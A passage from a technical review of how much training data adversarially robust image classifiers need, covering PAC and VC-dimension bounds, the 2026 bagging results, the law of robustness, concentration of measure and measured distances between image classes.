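The gap can be much larger when inputs are strings of d bits (points on the hypercube) and the attacker can flip some of them. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) studies monotone conjunctions, rules that are true only when every bit in some unknown set equals 1. Ordinary learning of these rules takes a number of examples proportional to d. When inputs are uniformly random, a polynomial number of examples is enough for robust learning if the attacker can flip on the order of log d bits, but not if the attacker can flip more. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) sharpens the lower bound by showing that, for any constant κ below 2 and large enough d, robust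 learning against k flips takes at least 2^(κk) examples.

Suppose the unknown set has 20 bits and the attacker may flip 10. About one in a million random inputs satisfies the rule, so a learner with far fewer examples will probably see only "no" answers and learn nothing about which bits matter. But the attacker can make more than half of all inputs satisfy the rule, because a typical input has only about 10 of the 20 bits wrong.

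This gap depends on the definition of robust error. Gourdeau and colleagues count an error when the classifier disagrees with the true rule at the altered input, so the correct answer can change during the attack. In image experiments, the altered picture keeps its original label. Under the image definition, a classifier that always answered "no" would have a robust error of one in a million and the example would have no gap, so the exponential bound is weak evidence about images.

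### When more data widens the difference between models

*More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) measures the difference in test loss between a robustly trained model and an ordinary one on unaltered test data. This difference is neither robust error nor the sample complexity ratio, so it does not show that robust learning gets harder as data accumulate. The paper is one of two from 2020 that are easy to misread this way.

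Their main case is Gaussian data with a linear loss, −y(w·x), and a fixed limit on the size of each weight. Let every coordinate have mean μ and noise σ. If ε is below μ, the difference between the two models grows as long as

n < max{3/2, 2 log(1/(1 − ε/μ))} · (σ/μ)²

With enough further data, the gap shrinks towards zero, unless the perturbation size ε is above the class mean μ, in which case the gap grows with every added example. Much the same has been proved for Bernoulli data.

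In the worked Gaussian example, this formula implies that the difference in loss on unaltered data grows until at least 36 examples at d = 3,072 and 250 at d = 150,528. The averaging learner needs only 5 and 14 examples, respectively, to reach a robust error of 1%, so this difference can grow even when robustness requires little data. When ε exceeds μ, the attacker can erase the whole difference between the classes, and no learner can reach the target.

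Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, measure the robust model's own loss on unaltered data. They report that this loss falls steadily with more training data when the budget is small and eventually rises when the budget is at least as large as the class mean. For budgets just below the mean, they report that it falls, rises and then falls again.

That three-stage result depends on a mistaken formula that both papers use. When the training average of a coordinate is smaller than ε, the formula gives the coordinate full weight with the wrong sign. The correct weight is zero, which gives a lower worst-case training loss. With this correction, the difference that Chen and colleagues study is half as large at every n, and their conditions for growth and decline still hold. But the intermediate rise disappears, because the robust model's loss now falls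 with every added example whenever ε is below the mean. Min and colleagues also find a rise followed by a fall in a separate simulation that counts errors instead of using the linear loss. The simulation uses one coordinate, with mean and noise both equal to 1, and the effect appears when ε is between 0.7 and 1.0.

They also prove that extra training data can raise classification error on a small artificial problem, the Manhattan model. Pairs of points lie at heights μ and −μ in separate columns, and the classifier draws a boundary whose height can vary by column. In columns without training examples, the boundary stays at zero, which is correct. If ε exceeds 2μ, a single positive example pushes the boundary below the negative point in its column, so the classifier mislabels that point. Each new example therefore raises the expected standard error. But an ε this large again lets the attacker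 make the classes indistinguishable.

All these results concern fixed training rules. The best possible learner can ignore surplus examples, so extra data never raise its error, and these results do not change its sample complexity. The difference between robust and ordinary training on unaltered data can also disappear as data increase. In a regression problem in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019), both converge to the optimal solution with unlimited data.

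*Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (2022) measures robust error on CIFAR-10 against an attacker who masks a patch of 2 by 2 pixels. Adversarial training gives a higher robust error than ordinary training on small subsets of the dataset, but a lower one with more data. An experiment with few images can therefore overstate how much data robustness requires if adversarial training is the only method tested.

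The table compares the data requirements for distributions with proved bounds. Constants are omitted, and β is the target error.

| Distribution and attack | Allowed classifiers | Standard requirement | Robust requirement | What decides the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, σ of order d^(1/4), small fixed ε | Any | 1 | ε²√d, up to a factor of log d | Noise scale |
| Bernoulli, τ of order d^(−1/4), ε < 1 | Any | 1 | 1 | Discreteness |
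| Bernoulli, τ of order d^(−1/4), ε of order τ | Linear | 1 | At least √d/log d | Restriction to linear classifiers |
| Separated classes, attack uses up the margin | Linear | At most A²/β | At least d/β, for very small β | No margin left |
| Separated classes, wide margin remains | Linear | At most A²/β | At most A_r²/β | Margin left after the attack |
| Random bits labelled by a conjunction, k flips | Any | d | At least 2^(κk), for any κ < 2 | Attacker can reach rare inputs and change the true label |

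## Learning theory that holds for every distribution

Every bound in the table above assumes a particular distribution, and photographs follow none of these distributions. Another branch of learning theory assumes nothing about the distribution and instead limits the set of classifiers that the learner is compared against. A 2026 result from this branch seems to contradict the Gaussian gap. It shows that, in the worst case, robust learning needs no more data than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor.

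### PAC learning and VC dimension

Leslie Valiant introduced probably approximately correct (PAC) learning in 1984. In this framework, a learner is given a class of classifiers, such as all linear ones, and n labelled examples from an unknown distribution. It must return a classifier whose error is at most β above that of the best one in the class. It may fail with a small probability η, because a sample can be unrepresentative. The sample complexity is the smallest n with which some learner succeeds on every distribution. The realizable case assumes that some classifier in the class makes no errors, and the agnostic case drops this assumption.

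The flexibility of the class determines how much data the learner needs. The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, measures this flexibility as the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can label the corners of a triangle in all eight ways but cannot label any four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is three. For linear classifiers on d coordinates it is d + 1, or 3,073 at the size of a CIFAR-10 image. When a class can label a set of points in every way, the learner cannot infer the labels of some points from the others, so it has to see most of them.

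Write V for the VC dimension. As *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* recounts, the upper and lower bounds for ordinary learning are both linear in V. In the realizable case the requirement is of the order of

(V + log(1/η)) / β

and in the agnostic case β² replaces β. A learner that simply picks the classifier in the class with the fewest training errors comes close to this rate.

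The robust version of the problem counts robust errors instead. The obvious learner is a robust minimizer, which picks whichever classifier in the class makes the fewest robust errors on the training set. Adversarial training approximates this with a neural network.

### Where a single classifier fails

Robust minimizers work well for linear classifiers. In *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018) defined an adversarial VC dimension, which is based on the patterns of robust errors a class can produce. They answered a question raised by Schmidt and colleagues by showing that this dimension stays at d + 1 for linear classifiers under an ℓ∞ or Euclidean budget. They also constructed other classes for which an attacker makes the dimension arbitrarily larger or smaller.

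Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, found a class of VC dimension one on which every proper learner (one that must return a member of the class) fails. The construction uses 3m points, spaced so that the attacker cannot move two of them to the same place. Each classifier answers +1 everywhere except at m "holes", where it answers −1. Each of its holes is within the attacker's reach of a different point, and no two classifiers share a hole. The true label is always +1, and the data come from only 2m of the points, chosen so that one classifier has no holes near any of them.

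Without an attacker, every classifier in this class is perfect, so learning requires no data. When there is an attacker, a proper learner given m examples must return a classifier with m holes, but the examples don't determine which of the unseen points have zero probability. On some such distribution, its expected robust error is at least 1/4. Montasser and colleagues combined constructions of this kind for every m into a single class that no proper learner can learn robustly from any number of examples.

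In this construction, a majority vote of any three classifiers solves the problem, because no two share a hole and the vote is therefore +1 everywhere. The vote is not a member of the class, so a learner that returns it is improper. Montasser and colleagues proved that an improper learner of this kind succeeds for every class of finite VC dimension and against every attack. Their learner trains robust minimizers on small subsets of the data and combines them by boosting, which gives more weight to the cases that the classifiers so far get wrong. It stops when the majority is right on every allowed version of every training example. The final vote depends on only a few of the examples, which is how they bound its error on new ones.

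Their bound on the number of examples was of order V·V*/β, up to logarithmic factors. V* is the dual VC dimension, which is the VC dimension with the roles of points and classifiers swapped. For linear classifiers V* is about d, so the bound was of order d²/β. For other classes V* can be as large as 2^(V+1) − 1, which is about two million when V is 20. They left open whether robust learning needs that much data.

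### Down to the ordinary rate

The VC dimension can also greatly overstate how many examples robust learning needs. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning*, consider linear classifiers on infinitely many coordinates, with an attacker who can change all but d of them without limit. The VC dimension is infinite, so ordinary PAC learning is impossible, but robust learning takes only about d examples because the learner can ignore every coordinate that the attacker controls. This is consistent with the rule that the sample complexity ratio is at least one, because the robust problem assumes that a robust classifier exists, which excludes most of the distributions that make the ordinary problem impossible. The same paper defines a more complicated dimension, specific to each pair of hypothesis class and attack, that gives the number of examples needed for robust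 learning up to logarithmic factors.

In August 2026, Montasser removed the factor V* from the realizable bound in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, reducing it to the ordinary rate. In September, Steve Hanneke and Amirreza Shaeiri published an independent proof in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*. They also matched the ordinary rate in the agnostic case, where Montasser's bound has extra logarithmic factors. No learner can improve on these rates for all attacks at once, because the attacks covered include leaving the input unchanged.

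The new bounds do not contain the attack budget, the pixel dimension or the number of allowed perturbations. This matters for images because earlier bounds for attacks with k options multiplied V by log k, which is large for images. At a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in an 8-bit CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 settings, so k can be as large as 17^3,072 and log k can reach about 8,700. For ImageNet at 4/255, log k can reach about 331,000.

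Montasser and colleagues noted in 2019 that proper learners, which return one classifier from their class, sometimes cannot avoid a factor of log k in the amount of data they need. Since log k is proportional to the number of pixels, d, a proper learner could in the worst case need data in proportion to d even when a voting learner does not. The paper left open whether neural networks of practical interest show this difference. If these networks do, experiments that train one network at a time would overstate how much data robustness requires.

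### How binomial bagging works

Bagging is an old technique that trains many classifiers on random resamples of the data and lets them vote. Hanneke and Shaeiri's version, binomial bagging, has three steps in the realizable case:

1. Toss a coin for each training example and keep the example if it lands heads.
2. Train a robust minimizer on the examples kept, which are about half of the total.
3. Do this for all 2ⁿ possible outcomes of the coin tosses, and label each input by majority vote.

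An altered input that one classifier gets wrong is enough to fool that classifier on its own, but to fool the majority vote, an attacker needs a single altered input that at least half of the classifiers get wrong.

In their proof, Hanneke and Shaeiri count leave-one-out errors. They set aside each training example in turn, run the procedure on the other n − 1, and check whether the attacker can fool the vote on the example left out. They prove that q, the number of examples on which the attacker succeeds, is at most 60V, however large n is.

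The proof first shows that many of the classifiers make many errors. For each of the q examples, it fixes one altered version that fools the vote. Any classifier trained on the original example labels this version correctly, because a robust minimizer makes no robust errors on its own training set in the realizable case. Half of all subsets omit the example, and at least half of the classifiers trained on those subsets get the altered version wrong, so at least a quarter of all the classifiers get it wrong. The average classifier therefore errs on at least q/4 of the q altered versions. Since no classifier can err on more than q, at least 1/16 of the classifiers err on q/5 or more.

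They then show that so many errors are incompatible with a small VC dimension. On q points, a class of VC dimension V can produce at most (eq/V)^V different patterns of errors when q is larger than V, where e is about 2.718. This is far fewer than the 2^q conceivable patterns. Some pattern with at least q/5 errors must therefore be common, and arise from at least a share 1/(16(eq/V)^V) of the subsets. But a subset can give rise to it only by omitting every example on which the pattern has an error, and the chance that q/5 coin tosses all come up tails is 2^(−q/5). Hence

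2^(q/5) ≤ 16 · (eq/V)^V

The left side grows exponentially with q and the right side only as a power of q, so the inequality fails once q reaches 60V.

A fresh example is statistically no different from one the procedure left out, so the expected robust error after training on n − 1 examples is at most 60V/n. With V = 10 and n = 100,000, this bound is 0.6% for any distribution and any attack.

Hanneke and Shaeiri get a guarantee that holds with high probability instead of on average by running the procedure on the first t examples, for every t from about n/4 to n − 1, and taking a majority vote of the results. In the agnostic case a plain majority is too crude, so the learner records the share of classifiers that vote for each label, averages these shares over many values of t, and uses a held-out third of the data to choose the share at which the label switches.

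The exact procedure can't be run in practice, since 50,000 training images have about 10^15,051 subsets. A random sample of subsets gives nearly the same vote, but the sample size has to grow with V*. Montasser's method, which resamples with replacement, needs a number of robust minimizers proportional to V* + log(1/η), far fewer than the roughly n^V that the 2019 learner needed. Montasser also proves that for some classes, any learner that uses fewer than V* robust minimizers can fail however many examples it has. For a class with V = 20, this can mean two million runs of adversarial training. In ordinary learning, a vote of three classifiers is enough for the optimal rate, so in the worst case robustness requires extra computing time instead of extra data.

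The theory also assumes that each run finds a true robust minimizer, which adversarial training of a deep network does not guarantee. Hanneke and Shaeiri still suggest trying the idea on networks, and ask whether voting would reduce robust overfitting, the loss of robust test accuracy late in training.

### Why the Gaussian gap survives

Hanneke and Shaeiri describe their result as showing "no additional distribution-free statistical cost". The word "distribution-free" is essential because PAC theory considers how many examples are needed for the hardest distribution, first without an attacker and then with one. The two numbers agree up to a constant, but the hardest distribution may be different in each case. Schmidt and colleagues instead compared the two tasks within one family of Gaussian distributions.

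Suppose there were only two kinds of data. For the first, ordinary learning takes 1 example and robust learning takes 50. For the second, both take 100. The worst case is then 100 examples for both ordinary and robust learning, even though robust learning takes 50 times as many examples on the first kind of data.

This applies to linear classifiers on Gaussian data. The best robust error in the earlier worked example is practically zero, so the realizable rate applies and the worst-case requirement is of order d/β. The table compares this requirement with the Gaussian figures for a target error of 1% and ε = 0.25, omitting the constants in d/β.

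| | d = 3,072 | d = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest distribution, ordinary or robust learning | about 307,000 | about 15 million |
| Gaussian model, robust learning by averaging | 5 | 14 |
| Gaussian model, ordinary learning | 1 | 1 |

The number of examples needed for robust learning on the Gaussian data grows like √d, which is far below the worst-case requirement, which grows like d. The ratio of robust to ordinary sample requirements is large because ordinary learning on this family needs so few examples. The PAC theorem would also allow a much larger ratio, since a family could need one example for ordinary learning and nearly the worst-case number for robust learning.

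The separated classes described earlier come closer to that extreme. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that Cullina and colleagues' result could not have shown the gap for these classes, because it guarantees only that some distribution is hard to learn robustly, and that distribution might be just as hard to learn without an attacker.

Nor can voting remove the Gaussian gap, because the lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues covers improper learners too.

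### What the ceiling implies for images

The 2026 theorem gives an upper bound on the number of examples needed for photographs, if some class of VC dimension V contains a classifier with no robust error on them. In that case, about V/β examples are enough to learn a classifier with robust error β. The learning algorithm must be given the class, which serves as its prior knowledge about images, but it needs no information about how images are distributed.

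Suppose a two-class problem has 50,000 training images, as many as CIFAR-10. The explicit bound of 60V/n then guarantees an expected robust error of 10% only if V is at most 83. With ImageNet's 1.28 million images, V could be at most about 2,100. Linear classifiers on raw CIFAR-10 pixels have V = 3,073, which is too large for either guarantee, and they classify photographs poorly anyway. Montasser and colleagues extended their 2019 bounds to problems with more than two classes, which need a measure of flexibility other than V.

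Neural networks are far more flexible than this. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) covers networks built from piecewise linear units, which include the most common kind. It shows that the largest VC dimension of such a network with W weights and L layers is of the order of W·L·log W, unless the number of layers is close to the number of weights. For 10 million weights and 20 layers, this is about three billion if the constant is ignored, more than 2,000 times the number of ImageNet training images. If robust classifiers need especially large networks, as some theory suggests, the largest VC dimension is higher still.

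This upper bound is of little use because it far exceeds the data needed even for ordinary learning. Networks with millions of weights reach about 95% standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 50,000 images, so photographs are far from the hardest distribution for ordinary learning. The theorem leaves open two possibilities for robust learning. Photographs could be equally far from the hardest distribution there too, in which case robust learning would need about as much data as ordinary learning, or they could resemble the Gaussian model, where the ordinary task is much easier than the robust one.

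The promise of equal rates also assumes that the best achievable errors are equal, and for photographs they may not be. In the agnostic case, Hanneke and Shaeiri bound the excess robust error, meaning the error above the best in the class, by a constant times

√(R*·(V + log(1/η))/n) + (V + log(1/η))/n

where R* is the lowest robust error in the class. Ordinary learning obeys the same formula with the lowest standard error in place of R*. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the lowest robust error is 12%, the lowest standard error is 0.5%, and the learner has to come within two percentage points of each. With the constant set to one and η ignored, the formula gives about 390V examples for the robust task and 80V for the ordinary one. The robust requirement is then nearly five times as large, and all of the difference comes from the higher error that even the best robust classifier makes.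 The pixel dimension plays no direct part in it.

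## The case that complex data make the gap larger

General learning theory allows photographs to have a large gap or none. One reason to expect a large gap is that photographs are far more complicated than two Gaussian clouds. The argument has four premises, each with published theorems behind it:

1. Photographs contain the Gaussian problem, so classifying them robustly takes at least as many examples.
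2. On complex data, a robust classifier has to be far more complicated than an accurate one.
3. A function that fits the training data and also varies smoothly needs resources that grow with the dimension.
4. In high dimensions, almost every input lies close to one that the classifier gets wrong.

These premises support a larger sample complexity ratio only if complex data increase the number of training examples needed for robust learning but not for ordinary learning.

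### Inheriting the Gaussian lower bound

Schmidt and colleagues point out that more complicated distributions that can "simulate" the Gaussian model inherit its hardness. They do not define the word, but the claim holds if some procedure T turns Gaussian examples into labelled images under these conditions:

- T keeps each example's label and does not use the mean vector θ, which the learner does not know.
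- For every θ, the resulting images follow a distribution P_θ that the image learner must be able to handle.
- Two Gaussian inputs within ε of each other in every coordinate become images within the image budget of each other in every pixel.

Suppose a learner could use n images from any P_θ to train a robust classifier. Someone with n Gaussian examples could convert them to images with T, train the learner on those images, and apply T to each new input before classifying it. Any allowed attack on the Gaussian input would become an allowed attack on the image, so the combined classifier would be at least as robust as the image classifier. The image learner therefore needs at least as many examples as the Gaussian lower bound requires.

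This bound applies to the whole family of distributions P_θ, because the Gaussian proof averages over unknown means. Photographs of cats and dogs have only one distribution, and a learner built for it could succeed with far fewer examples. To apply the bound to photographs, we would have to specify the other distributions the learner must handle, such as ones in which a different pattern of pixels separates cats from dogs. Schmidt and colleagues do not construct such a family for photographs.

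Complex data also cannot always be simulated from Gaussian examples. T uses only the Gaussian example, so the image it produces cannot contain more information about the class than the example did. Suppose we add one coordinate to the Gaussian model that always equals the label, +1 or −1. The data are now more complex and still contain the whole Gaussian problem, but with ε = 0.25 a classifier can rely on the new coordinate alone. A learner that doesn't know which coordinate this is can find it from two examples, because it is the only one whose value times the label is the same in both. Photographs may contain both cues that survive small perturbations, such as an animal's outline, and cues that don't.

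Even a valid simulation would carry over only a minimum number of examples, not the ratio between the number needed for robustness and the number needed for ordinary accuracy. At ImageNet's dimension, the best learner in the worked Gaussian example needs 9 examples for robustness. Networks trained from scratch already need far more than 9 photographs for ordinary accuracy, so this minimum does not show that robustness needs extra data. If photographs were a mixture of 1,000 separate Gaussian problems, both requirements would rise roughly a thousandfold and the ratio would stay near 9.

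Schmidt and colleagues give two reasons their bound might not apply to images. The noise σ may be much smaller in real images than in their model, and the number of examples needed for robustness falls with σ². The learner may also have prior knowledge that lets it succeed for the values of θ that occur in real data while failing for most others. Convolutional and pooling layers already build in some such knowledge. The conventional wisdom is not to build in much more, but Schmidt and colleagues suggest that following it may reduce robustness.

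Prior knowledge can greatly reduce the number of examples needed. In the worked example at d = 150,528, the averaging learner needs 14 examples. If θ is also known to be constant across each 4 by 4 block of pixels in each colour, the learner can average each block, which divides the noise variance by 16 without changing the class means or the attacker's budget. By the same formula, a single training example then gives a robust error of about 0.2%, so the gap disappears. Photographs would benefit less, because neighbouring pixels tend to vary together and averaging cancels less of their variation.

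### Robust classifiers that need enormous networks

*Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) studies how large a network has to be to classify robustly. Its main construction resembles a chessboard on which every square has an arbitrary label, +1 or −1. Each square has one data point, placed just above the board if the label is +1 and just below it if −1.

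Without an attacker, a linear rule can classify every point perfectly by whether it is above or below the board. But an attacker can move every point onto the board, so a robust classifier has to learn the label of each square. A perfect robust classifier exists, because points on different squares are too far apart for the attacker to make them coincide. With d coordinates and K squares along each side, the board has K^(d−1) squares, or about 10^2,146 for K = 5 and d = 3,072.

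Li and colleagues prove that for some labelling of the board, every network with fewer than about K^((d−1)/6) weights has a robust error above a fixed constant. If small networks could keep the error below that constant for every labelling, they could produce so many label patterns on the same points that their VC dimension would be at least a twentieth of the number of squares. But the VC dimension of such networks grows only polynomially with their size, so networks that do this must be exponentially large.

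Fitting the training set robustly takes far fewer weights. Li and colleagues show that about N·d weights are enough for zero robust training error on N well-separated examples, or about 154 million weights for CIFAR-10. They conjecture that robust accuracy drops from training to test because practical networks have limited expressive power, rather than because training methods are poor.

Photographs probably vary in far fewer than d independent directions, so Li and colleagues also consider data on a surface of intrinsic dimension k. The required size is then exponential in k, up to a logarithmic factor in the exponent, instead of d. Their lower bound is of the order of

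(√(k/d) / s)^(k/2)

where s is the ℓ∞ distance between the classes. This grows with k only if s is below √(k/d). For example, with k = 30 and d = 3,072, the bound has no force once the classes are more than about 0.1 apart, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1.

Network size is also a different quantity from sample size, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. In the Gaussian model, a robust classifier is linear and needs only d weights, yet learning it takes extra data. A learner that already knows the labels on the board needs no examples, but it still needs an enormous network.

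If the labels are unknown, however, the same board also produces a huge gap in sample complexity. Li and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, but it follows from a short calculation. With d = 11 and K = 5, the board has about 9.8 million squares. If the squares are equally likely and their labels are random, any learner has an expected robust error of at least about 45% after one million examples, because it can only guess on squares it has not seen. The number of examples needed for the ordinary task grows only in proportion to d, and no examples are needed if the learner knows that height decides the class.

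The gap for complex data can therefore be far larger than √d, even when a perfect robust classifier exists and the learner can use any method. This is consistent with the 2026 PAC theorem, because a set of classifiers that includes every labelling of the squares has a VC dimension of at least the number of squares.

The gap on the board is so large because the labels follow no pattern. If one half of the board were positive and the other half negative, a few examples would be enough to label most of it correctly. People label attacked photographs correctly after seeing only a small fraction of all possible pictures, which suggests that the classes of photographs follow a learnable pattern.

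### The law of robustness

A second line of theory concerns smoothness, measured by a function's Lipschitz constant, which is the most its output can change per unit change in its input. If a network's constant is small, an attacker who changes the input slightly can change the output only slightly.

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that smoothness is expensive when labels are noisy. Let s² be the variance of the label noise, and suppose a network with p parameters fits n training examples so closely that its average squared error is below s² by a margin m. Then, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

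Lipschitz constant ≥ (m/s) · √(nd/p)

A network can fit n examples with about n parameters, but fitting them smoothly takes about nd.

The theorem assumes isoperimetry, meaning that any smooth function stays close to its average value on almost all inputs. Suppose the labels are random, +1 or −1, and let f be a function with Lipschitz constant L. Since f stays near its average, there is at least one of the two labels that it outputs with probability at most about e^(−d/L²). The probability that f matches n random labels is then at most about e^(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly e^p noticeably different functions. One of them is likely to fit the labels only if p is at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the formula above.

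Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with real networks in a discussion they call highly speculative. For MNIST, they assume an effective dimension between 15 and 150, so the law requires 1 to 10 million parameters. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke predict that good robust models need 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robust networks of the time had 0.1 to 1 billion.

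The ImageNet figure assumes 14 million images and an effective dimension of a few thousand. The commonly used version of ImageNet has 1.28 million training images, which lowers the prediction about elevenfold. Bubeck and Sellke also cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's effective dimension. Using this smaller image count and a dimension of 40 gives about 50 million parameters, which existing networks already exceed.

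None of this determines how many examples robustness needs. In the formula, n is the number of examples the network must fit, so more data raises the minimum Lipschitz constant. Doubling n without enlarging the network raises it by 41%. The law also applies only to networks whose training error is below the noise level, and Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training early could avoid this. Consistent with that, Rice and colleagues found that early stopping improves robust test accuracy.

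The factor d depends on isoperimetry, which nobody has established for photographs. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) drops this assumption. According to *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026), the resulting bound for arbitrary data of limited range is of order √(n/p), without d. Wu, Huang and Zhang also proved a bound of order n^(1/d) that does not depend on the number of parameters. Peter considers an intermediate case, in which smooth functions may deviate from their average more often than isoperimetry permits. Under this weaker condition, when a network has many more parameters than examples, the proven minimum number of parameters for a smooth fit falls from about nd to about n√d.

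Bubeck and Sellke's theorem is also difficult to apply to classification, because it is about functions with numerical outputs. Dividing a network's scores by 1,000 makes its Lipschitz constant 1,000 times smaller without changing any of its decisions. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) therefore replaces the constant with class stability, the average distance from an input to the decision boundary.

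Bubeck and Sellke called the relation between training error, smoothness and robust test error a "fantastic open problem". *Does Order Matter* (Mandal, Varadarajan and colleagues, February 2026) addressed it using Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of functions can match random signs assigned to n inputs. A low value limits how much worse the functions can do on fresh data than on training data.

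Mandal and colleagues prove that, for functions with a given Lipschitz constant, an attacker at most doubles the complexity of the squared loss. The loss near an input is worst where the function is highest or lowest within the attacker's reach. These highest and lowest values are themselves functions of the input, and both are as smooth as the original. The robust loss is the larger of these two functions' ordinary losses, so its complexity is at most the sum of theirs. Mandal and colleagues conclude that robust generalization doesn't change the order of the required Lipschitz constant, n^(1/d). The required constant does depend on the size of the attack when they consider only functions whose robust loss is already small.

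A twofold increase in complexity can still correspond to a large increase in data. For smooth functions on d-dimensional data, the complexity bound shrinks like n^(−1/d), so offsetting a doubling takes 2^d times as many examples, or 1,024 times as many when d = 10. Because these are upper bounds, they leave open whether robust learning needs this much data.

Mandal and colleagues also trained networks on MNIST and estimated how the Lipschitz constant changes with the number of examples. They found growth of the order n^(1/d), which matches the bound by Wu and colleagues rather than the √(nd/p) of Bubeck and Sellke. The two predictions are easy to tell apart in principle, since with an effective dimension of 10, a training set 60 times larger raises n^(1/d) by a factor of 1.5 and √n by a factor of 7.7. But computing a deep network's true Lipschitz constant is impractical, so they measured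 a lower bound from the data, and the true constant could grow faster than that bound.

### Concentration of measure

In high dimensions, a region that covers half of a space can be close to almost all of the rest. On a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, about 98.7% of the surface lies within 0.05 of any region that covers half of it. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. If a classifier assigns half the sphere to another class, an attacker can move almost any point into that half with a small change.

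Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, used this to prove that some tasks have no robust classifier. For images with pixels between 0 and 1, take any class to which the classifier assigns at most half of all possible images. A random image from this class is either misclassified or vulnerable to a change of Euclidean length ε with probability at least

1 − U · e^(−2πε²) / (2πε)

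Here U is the highest density of the class relative to a uniform distribution over all possible pixel values. The formula does not depend on the training set, so it applies even to a classifier trained on unlimited data. If it ruled out the target error for photographs, no amount of data would be enough, and the sample complexity ratio would be infinite.

The bound is too weak to establish this. The usual CIFAR-10 budget allows changes of Euclidean length up to 1.74, and at that length the bound is informative only if U is below about 2 billion. If every pixel value in a class avoided just 1% of its range, U would exceed 10^13. For an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the formula gives a negative probability for every class. Schmidt and colleagues object to a similar impossibility result because it would apply equally to human vision, yet people easily recognise the altered pictures.

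Shafahi and colleagues argue that a dataset's complexity affects robustness more than its number of pixels does. They enlarged MNIST digits to 56 by 56 pixels by repeating each pixel, which gives 3,136 coordinates, close to CIFAR-10's 3,072. CIFAR-10 classifiers were still far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. They attribute this at least partly to the maximum robustness any classifier can achieve being lower on CIFAR-10. But the two training sets are similar in size, so the result would be the same if CIFAR-10 simply needed more examples.

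Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning*, proved a result that does concern data. In their setting a perfect robust classifier always exists, but finding it can take exponentially many examples. Suppose a learner has n examples, and two possible rules disagree on only one input in 100n. The training set will probably contain no input on which they disagree, so the learner can't tell which rule is true and will make errors in that small region. In a concentrated space, an attacker with a large enough budget can reach even this region from 99% of inputs. To prevent this, the learner must shrink the region until it is out of reach. If inputs have a typical length of about d and the attacker can move them by b, this takes at least

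e^(c·b²/d)

examples for some constant c. The bound is strong when b is close to proportional to d, but only a constant when b is √d.

Diochnos and colleagues define robust error the same way as Gourdeau and colleagues, so the correct answer can change during the attack. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (2022) calls this the exact-in-the-ball definition, and calls the one used in image experiments constant-in-the-ball. Diochnos and colleagues note that the two definitions agree when no allowed change to an input alters its true class, and they give images as an example.

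But their theorem cannot apply in that case. An attacker who can move almost any input into a region containing a tiny share of inputs can also move it into each of the true classes, which are much larger. Almost every input could then change its true class, whereas photographs almost always keep theirs at the usual budgets. Diochnos and colleagues leave open the sample complexity of images and of the constant-in-the-ball definition.

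A more plausible version of the premise treats each class separately. Photographs of cats could be far from photographs of dogs, yet spread out enough that an attacker could reach a small region of misclassified images from most cat photographs. A classifier could then have a low standard error but a high robust error, even though the attack never changes the true class, and removing that region might take a great deal of data. Whether photographs are concentrated in this way at the usual perturbation budgets has to be measured.

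### The weakest premise

Inheritance is the weakest of the four premises, although it is the only one that would transfer the Gaussian bound directly. It requires a family of image distributions that nobody has specified, and it requires photographs to have no feature more robust than those in the Gaussian model. The other premises rest on sound theorems, but these mostly concern network size, smoothness or the best achievable error rather than the amount of data needed.

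Even without the inheritance argument, someone who expects a large gap could cite the chessboard example, where complexity alone makes robust learning require exponentially more data. They could add that convolutional networks already have assumptions about images built in and are still not robust, so avoiding the Gaussian bound may be harder than it sounds. On this view, photographs contain many rare combinations of features, and a robust classifier has to learn each one separately.

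The best reply is that complexity usually makes ordinary learning harder too. The ratio rises only if the ordinary learner can avoid the complexity by using an easy cue that the attacker can erase, like the height of the points above the board. Photographs do seem to contain such cues, but human vision suggests that they also contain robust ones. The amount of data needed to learn the robust cues depends on the structure of photographs, and none of these theorems describes that structure closely enough to give a number.

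## Measurements of natural image data

Researchers have tried to measure the two properties of photographs that matter most for the gap in sample complexity. The first is whether any robust classifier exists at the usual perturbation budgets, because without one the sample complexity ratio is infinite. The second is how many dimensions photographs actually occupy, because the Gaussian gap grows with dimension.

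### Distances between classes

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can make two images identical only if no pixel differs by more than 2ε, since each image can move by up to ε towards the other. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the distance from every training and test image to the closest training image of another class. The table compares the smallest distances they found with the usual budgets. Restricted ImageNet contains a subset of ImageNet's classes.

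| Image set | Usual budget ε | 2ε | Closest training pair | Closest test–training pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.063 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
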